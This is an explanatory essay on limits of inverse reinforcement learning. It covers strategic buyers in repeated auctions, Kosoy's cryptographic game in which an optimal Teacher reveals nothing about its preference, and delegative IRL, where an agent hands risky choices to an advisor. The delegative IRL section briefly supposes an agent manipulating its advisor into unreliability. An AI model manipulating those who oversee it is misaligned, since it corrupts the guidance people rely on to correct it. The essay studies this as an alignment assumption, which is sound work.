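All three rows have the same possible preferences, buildings and prior probabilities. The correct conclusion depends on whether the observer will help or hinder the player and how the player expects the observer to respond.

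An observer that doesn't know whether the other player is a friend or an opponent can't tell from this visit. It would have to infer the relationship as well as the reward, or choose a next move that is reasonably safe in either case.

### When interests partly conflict

Most relationships lie between these extremes. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but the buyer wants the seller to underestimate how much the buyer values the item. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in each of T rounds and sees only whether the buyer accepts the price.

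A buyer can easily fool an ordinary no-regret pricing algorithm by refusing every price above a few cents. The algorithm learns to charge a few cents, and has low regret because no higher price would have sold anything. Searching for the buyer's valuation by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices also fails. According to *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014), the seller's loss relative to a seller who knows the valuation can then grow in proportion to T.

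Amin and colleagues' solution is to make lying unprofitable for an impatient buyer. The seller starts at the highest possible price, 1, and multiplies it by a number β just below 1 after each refusal. The buyer discounts future gains by γ, while the seller does not discount. Let H be the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … over the T rounds, which is close to the effective horizon in a long game. A buyer with valuation v will start buying by about the time the price reaches

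v / ( 1 + (1 − β)H )

and will buy in every round after that. Suppose v is 0.8, γ is 0.9 and there are a million rounds. With the β that Amin and colleagues recommend, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. The buyer starts buying after at most about 235 rounds, at a price no more than about 1% below the valuation. The seller's total loss is at most about 4% of what it could have earned by knowing v from the start.

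This method fails when the buyer is patient. Amin and colleagues prove that every pricing algorithm has a worst-case loss at least proportional to H. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, H equals T, so the average loss per round never goes to zero. The seller can learn the valuation only because the buyer cares less about the future than the seller does.

For repeated games more generally, theorists have mainly described which payoffs are possible at equilibrium. Renault reviews the case of two patient players, only one of whom knows the state. In one type of equilibrium, called a joint plan, the informed player first signals through its actions, and the two then follow an agreed pattern of play, with punishment for anyone who departs from it. In each state, the informed player must do equally well with every signal it might send and no better with any other signal, so it reveals only information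 it has no reason to misrepresent. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved in 1995 that such an equilibrium always exists when players care about long-run average payoffs. In other equilibria, the informed player reveals information gradually, with no fixed limit on the number of steps.

*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) gives a similar description for discounted games with two states, assuming that the observer knows its own payoffs. If the players are patient enough, equilibria with a limited number of revealing rounds can approximate every equilibrium payoff.

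*Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) covers games in which each player privately knows its own payoffs. If players do not discount future payoffs and have suitable punishments available, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as some equilibrium in which the players reveal everything. Players may still reveal less, since a less revealing equilibrium can give them identical payoffs. The result fails for patient players who discount. An observer inferring rewards from such players still has to assume which equilibrium they are playing, and therefore how much their actions reveal.

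## A game in which optimal behaviour reveals nothing

The thief in the repeated game hid a preference because the guard would have exploited it. *IRL is hard* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2016), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a game in which a player plays optimally, without trying to hide anything, and still reveals nothing to the observer. The observer knows the rules, how an optimal player behaves, and all but one bit of the player's reward function. To learn that bit in a reasonable time, the observer would have to break public-key encryption.

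"Reasonable" here means polynomial time. If the messages in the game are n bits long, the observer's computing time may grow like n² or n¹⁰, but not like 2ⁿ. Everyone else in the game also works in polynomial time.

### Public-key encryption

A public-key encryption scheme uses a pair of keys. Anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but decrypting it in polynomial time requires the private key. Kosoy uses a trapdoor permutation, a scheme that turns each n-bit message into a different n-bit string. Every string therefore decrypts to exactly one message, so someone who publishes an encrypted message is committed to it.

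The game also requires extracting a single bit from a message. Given a message x and a string t of the same length, the parity t·x is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where t has a 1, and 0 otherwise. If x is 1011 and t is 0110, the relevant bits of x are the second and third, which are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1.

### One episode

The Student observes the Teacher to infer its preferences, and later has to take the Teacher's place. The Gamemaster runs the environment. The Adversary's reward is the negative of the Teacher's. The Teacher's reward depends on a bit α, which the Teacher and the Gamemaster know. The Student initially considers 0 and 1 equally likely. Each episode has six steps.

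1. The Gamemaster creates two new pairs of keys and publishes the two public keys.
2. The Adversary sends the Gamemaster a string s of 2n bits, a bit g and a number h, which is 1 or 2. The others don't see these until the end.
3. The Teacher publishes two strings, y₁ and y₂. When playing optimally, it picks two messages x₁ and x₂ at random and encrypts one with each key.
4. The Gamemaster decrypts both strings, tosses a coin β, and publishes two random strings t₁ and t₂ that satisfy a condition. If β = 0, both parities, t₁·x₁ and t₂·x₂, must equal 1 − α. If β = 1, the two parities must differ, so exactly one of them equals α.
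5. The Teacher chooses one of the two messages, i, and publishes its original text x.
6. The Gamemaster publishes s, g and h.

The Teacher's reward is the sum of three terms. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and y₁y₂ is the string y₁ followed by the string y₂.

r₁ = [x encrypts to yᵢ] · (1 + [tᵢ·x = α])
r₂ = −[s·y₁y₂ = g]
r₃ = −[tᵢ·x ≠ α] · [i = h]

The first term contains the Teacher's actual goal. The Teacher gets 1 for correctly revealing a message and another 1 if that message has parity α. The order of the steps matters because a Teacher who could choose its messages after seeing t₁ and t₂ would always include one with parity α. The other two terms are penalties that depend on the Adversary's guesses.

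### Why watching does not help

An optimal Teacher reveals a message with parity α if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the two messages at random. This gives four cases.

| α | β | Parities of the two messages | Parity the Teacher reveals | Parity that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

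Whatever α is, the Teacher reveals a parity of 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half. The Student could interpret the parity if it knew β, but β is the result of the Gamemaster's private coin toss.

The hidden parity always equals 1 − α, so a Student who could decrypt the other message would learn α from a single episode. The Student has the encrypted string, the public key and t, but not the private key. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that predicting the parity of a random selection of a message's bits is as hard as recovering the whole message. If the encryption is secure, the Student's best guess at the hidden parity is right only negligibly more often than a coin toss.

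More episodes don't change this. The keys are new each time, so work on one episode's encryption doesn't help with the next, and the sum of polynomially many negligible advantages is still negligible. The bounds on imitation don't help either, because a game with n-bit messages has more than 2ⁿ states.

With unlimited computing power, the Student could encrypt every possible message until one matched the published string. For 256-bit messages this could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. The data therefore determine α, whereas in the Stag Hunt even a perfect record of play fitted many different payoff tables. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a limit that no amount of computing power can overcome. If the observer doesn't know how rational an agent is, the agent's behaviour can't determine its rewards, however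 many environments the observer sees it in. For example, an agent that always does the best thing under one reward function behaves exactly like an agent that always does the worst thing under the negative of that function.

### What not knowing the bit costs

Suppose the Adversary makes its guesses at random. A player who knows α gets an r₁ of 2 when β = 1 and 1 when β = 0, for an average of 3/2. The Adversary's guess about the parity of y₁y₂ is right half the time, so r₂ averages −1/2. The r₃ penalty applies half the time when β = 0 and never when β = 1, so r₃ averages −1/4. The average total is 3/4.

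A player who is wrong about α looks for a message with parity 1 − α and always finds one. The player never earns the bonus, so r₁ is 1, and risks the last penalty in every episode, so r₃ averages −1/2.

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right about α** | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Wrong about α** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Guesses α at random** | 5/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 | 3/8 |

A Student that has watched the Teacher for a million episodes can expect 3/8 in its first episode in charge, the same as one that has never watched. Kosoy states that no polynomial-time Student does significantly better than a lazy one that ignores the Teacher.

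After the first episode, the lazy Student can improve too. A Student who plays the Teacher's part chooses x₁ and x₂ itself, so it can calculate both parities. If they are equal, β is 0 and both parities are 1 − α, so the Student learns α without ever seeing a reward. On average this takes two episodes.

To close this gap, the Gamemaster can set β = 1 whenever the Student is in charge. Kosoy uses this change to extend the result to a Teacher and Student who take turns. With β = 1, the parities always differ when the Student plays, so the Student learns nothing from its own episodes. It would earn 3/2 per episode if it knew α, but it earns 3/4 by guessing.

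### What the Adversary is for

Kosoy suggests that readers ignore the Adversary on a first reading and look only at r₁. With r₁ alone, the strategy described above is still optimal for the Teacher and still reveals nothing. But other strategies would be equally good, and some would reveal α.

For instance, the Teacher might always reveal message 1 when neither message has parity α. It would then reveal message 2 only when message 2 has parity α, so the Student would learn α the first time it did so. The r₃ term penalises this habit, because an Adversary who noticed it would always set h = 1, raising the Teacher's average penalty from 1/4 to 1/2.

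The Teacher might also use the same two messages in every episode. The Student would see message 1 in some episodes and message 2 in others, and could then calculate the hidden parities. Here r₂ provides the punishment. The Adversary sees the public keys before it chooses s and g, so it could encrypt the repeated messages itself, predict y₁y₂ and impose the penalty every time. More generally, if y₁y₂ is not uniformly random, some selection of its bits has an odd number of 1s more often or less often than half the time, and the Adversary can bet on that selection. (The rules should forbid an s consisting only of zeros. Its parity is always 0, so an Adversary who chose it together with g = 0 would win every time. The post doesn't exclude this.)

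With the Adversary present, the Teacher's uninformative strategy is essentially the only optimal one, in that no polynomial-time observer can distinguish any other optimal strategy from it. The Teacher and the Adversary play a zero-sum game with essentially one equilibrium, so the Student doesn't have to work out which equilibrium it is watching.

The result also applies to single-agent IRL if we treat the Adversary as part of the environment. The Adversary could be a program that has read the Teacher's source code, or a learning algorithm that adapts to the Teacher's earlier episodes.

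If the Teacher cares how well the Student will do later, it may deliberately send a signal, as in cooperative IRL. One commenter proposes that the Teacher sacrifice one episode and use its choice of message to state α. Kosoy accepts that a patient Teacher would make this sacrifice, but doubts that people could do the same, because they can't put their preferences into a formal code.

### The assumption about encryption

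The result is conditional because nobody has proved that any public-key scheme is secure. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that this question was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog). If P = NP, the Student can decrypt the messages in polynomial time and the counterexample fails.

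A related conjecture fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that for some positive number c, every algorithm for this problem needs time 2^(cN) on N variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by

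2^( O( N log log N / √(log N) ) )

This bears on Kosoy's game because decrypting a message, which means finding an x that encrypts to the published string, can be written as a 3-SAT problem. But the new algorithm is far from polynomial. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, the exponent equals N at N = 65,536, so the algorithm is no better than trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of N only when N reaches 2²⁵⁶.

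Translating a problem into 3-SAT also adds variables. If encrypting a 256-bit message takes 65,536 logical operations, the translated problem has roughly 65,536 variables. The algorithm's bound is then about 2^65,536 steps, whereas trying every message takes 2^256. Fortnow notes that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation needs too many variables. The refutation therefore does not contradict the assumption behind Kosoy's result.

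Attacks on particular encryption schemes are a more direct threat. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Kosoy's argument needs only one secure scheme, so it still holds if any particular one is broken. Refuting it would require showing that all such schemes can be broken. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* calls this much harder than breaking a single scheme, but argues that AI has a real chance of doing it.

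The newer schemes may not be permutations, but Kosoy thinks this requirement only simplifies the analysis. If public-key encryption turned out to be impossible but some functions were still hard to reverse, the counterexample would survive in a weaker form, in which the Gamemaster has no private key and needs far more computing time than the Teacher or the Student. If every such assumption failed, the counterexample would disappear, but we still wouldn't have an IRL algorithm that works in all polynomial-time environments.

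### The dispute over hostile environments

One objection in the comments on Kosoy's post is that the result is unsurprising, since a hostile environment can obviously stop you from learning. Kosoy replies that this isn't obvious, because bandit algorithms can keep their regret low against any sequence of rewards an opponent chooses. The objection is also wrong about the cause. The Adversary only removes the Teacher's other options and doesn't hide α. The Student would learn just as little from a Teacher who played the same strategy without an Adversary.

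A stronger objection is that the game has little in common with learning a person's complicated preferences in a non-hostile setting. This critic argues that computational hardness is an obstacle in practice only when someone has designed a problem to be hard, as in cryptography. Satisfiability problems are hard in theory, but SAT solvers are useful. Few people need the exact shortest route through a list of cities, and good approximate routes are easy to find.

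Kosoy disagrees and argues that computational hardness blocks people all the time. Kosoy thinks a machine that quickly solved arbitrary satisfiability problems would automate engineering design and mathematical proof and solve protein folding. Approximate answers may also be inadequate for preferences, where a small error could be catastrophic. Kosoy adds a point from Russell Impagliazzo and Levin that if cryptography is possible, some hard problems remain hard on average when instances are drawn almost uniformly at random, so hard cases are not confined to a few unusual instances.

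Events since 2016 support the critic on the practical question. Researchers now use AI to find mathematical proofs, one of the tasks Kosoy thought would need a breakthrough in solving hard problems, without having a fast algorithm for satisfiability. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. But he makes an exception for breaking codes, which is what Kosoy's Student has to do. Progress on ordinary hard problems therefore makes it more plausible that IRL usually works, but doesn't help in an environment that contains encryption.

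The point about average-case hardness is also weaker than it appears. It shows that someone can easily generate hard problems at random, but neither side offers evidence on whether the problems involved in learning a person's preferences resemble those random ones.

Kosoy's main reply is that if hostile environments really are a special case, the critics should be able to define a natural class of environments that excludes them but is still rich enough to include other agents about as capable as the Teacher. The critics don't define such a class, but answer that many "no free lunch" theorems rule out universal success in principle yet cause problems only in environments that act like a smarter opponent.

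Such a definition is hard to write. Limiting it to MDPs with few enough states to list would exclude Kosoy's game, but also opponents who can send long messages or keep secrets. Any class that allows every polynomial-time program as another agent contains the Gamemaster and the Adversary. The definition would have to restrict the other agents' goals or information, as well as their capabilities.

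One candidate is to require that the environment's rules not depend on the player's preferences. Kosoy's Gamemaster violates this, because it uses α to choose the parities. If it chose both parities by tossing coins instead, at least one would match α in three episodes out of four, so the Teacher would reveal α that often and the Student would soon notice. Roads and weather don't change in ways that cancel out the evidence about a driver's tastes, but other players' behaviour might, since at equilibrium it often depends on what they know about the player's rewards.

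But this restriction would not be enough. In an election where ballots are encrypted, the rules are the same whatever a voter wants, yet an observer who sees only the encrypted ballots can't tell how anyone voted.

Kosoy has proved that, if secure encryption exists, no polynomial-time IRL algorithm can be guaranteed to perform well in every polynomial-time environment. This holds even when the Teacher is perfectly rational and only one bit is unknown. The proof doesn't show how common the environments where IRL fails are. Kosoy's intuition is that in a typical complex environment, IRL would recover part of the important information and miss a significant part. The critics are right that one carefully built example can't settle how common these failures are, but their own evidence comes from other kinds of problem, so it gives no guarantee about IRL either. Kosoy argues that in AI safety,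 the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the bad cases are exceptional. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and someone who only wants to predict taxi routes could reasonably reject it.

### Taking over without the environment knowing

Kosoy proposes to fix this by letting the Student decide for each episode whether it or the Teacher plays, and hiding that decision from the environment. The Gamemaster then cannot set β = 1 only for the Student.

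In this game, the change is enough to reveal α. Suppose the Gamemaster sets β = 1 with probability q, whoever is playing. The Teacher then reveals parity α with probability q, so the Student can learn α by watching unless q = 1/2. If q = 1/2, half of the Student's own episodes have β = 0, and in any of those the Student can read α from the two equal parities.

For other environments, Kosoy sketches a more general strategy. In each episode, the Student chooses at random among four options:

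- act as a Teacher with α = 0 would;
- act as a Teacher with α = 1 would;
- let the real Teacher play;
- play whatever seems best given what it has learned so far.

The Student then compares the first three kinds of episode. If the environment responds to the real Teacher as it does to the imitation with α = 0, this is evidence that α is 0. The environment can't bias the comparison by treating the imitations differently, because it has no information about which episodes they are. In the fourth kind of episode, the Student can do better than the Teacher, which pure imitation would not allow.

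Kosoy thinks this approach probably leads to a polynomial-time algorithm with good guarantees, but doesn't prove it in the post. In practice, the environment would also have to be unable to tell the two players apart by other means. Kosoy says this is roughly true of a Twitter account that either a person or an AI might be running. It would be much harder to arrange for a robot standing next to its owner.

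### Delegative inverse reinforcement learning

Kosoy developed the idea of switching control in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). At each step, an agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor, whose action it then observes. Only the advisor knows the environment and the reward function. In the formal model, the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP and may depend on the whole history.

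Delegation also makes exploration safer. Some actions may be traps that destroy all future reward. An agent that tries everything will eventually fall into one, but an agent that avoids every action that might be a trap may never do anything useful. The agent in Kosoy's model can hand risky decisions to the advisor and learn from what the advisor does.

Kosoy proves that an agent with a suitable list of hypotheses, one of which is true, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as its planning horizon grows. The advisor may make mistakes, provided that bad ones are rare enough. If t is the effective horizon and performance is the average reward per step, wasting one step lowers performance by about 1/t. For a noisy maximum entropy advisor, an action that lowers performance by L is about e^(−κL) times as likely as the best action. Here κ measures how rational the advisor is,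 and the theorem requires κ to grow faster than t^(2/3).

If t is a million, t^(2/3) is 10,000. An advisor with κ = 10,000 can often make mistakes that lose up to about 100 steps' worth of reward. But a trap that destroys everything has an L close to 1, so the advisor may enter it only with a probability of about e^(−10,000). No human is that reliable, and even someone who made one fatal mistake in a million decisions would fall far short.

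A comment on the post explains the exponent 2/3 by balancing two kinds of loss. The agent acts alone if it expects this to cost less than a threshold of

1 / (κ t^(1/x)),

where x is a number to be chosen. Over about t steps, its own mistakes then cost up to t^(1 − 1/x)/κ. Each delegation costs about 1/κ because the advisor is imperfect, and the agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times, for a total of t^(2/x)/κ. The number of delegations is limited because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about something that matters, so on average each delegation reduces its uncertainty. A lower threshold means fewer mistakes by the agent but more delegations. The two losses are equal when x = 3, and both are then t^(2/3)/κ. They shrink to zero only if κ grows faster than t^(2/3).

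If κ grows in proportion to t, the average loss per step is on the order of t^(−1/3), so total regret over the horizon is on the order of t^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent delegates about 10,000 times and loses about 1% of the possible reward. This bound covers a single run in which mistakes can be permanent, whereas most regret bounds in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can start again after a mistake.

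The theorem allows the advisor to become unreliable, for example because the agent has manipulated it or someone has tampered with its messages. But while the advisor is still reliable, it has to avoid becoming unreliable on the assumption that the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong.

The advisor must also know the true environment. Some version of this assumption is unavoidable, because no agent can be sure of doing well if an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand. Kosoy therefore also considers an advisor who only has beliefs about the environment. If the agent is right to treat these beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up doing as well as anyone could with those beliefs.

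In October 2017 Kosoy published a version that requires much less of the advisor, who only has to avoid irreversible mistakes and take a nearly optimal action with some minimum probability. Regret then grows as t^(3/4), or about 3% of the possible reward over a million steps, again ignoring constants. This version makes exploration safe under more realistic conditions, but it covers only finite MDPs, and the agent sees the rewards directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. It also still assumes that the advisor can recognise every catastrophe in advance.

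Both theorems limit how much reward the agent loses while it learns, but not how much computing it needs. Kosoy explicitly sets computational limits aside. The theorems therefore don't settle the question raised by the cryptographic game, because they don't show that a polynomial-time Student could use delegation to learn what the Teacher wants in every environment.
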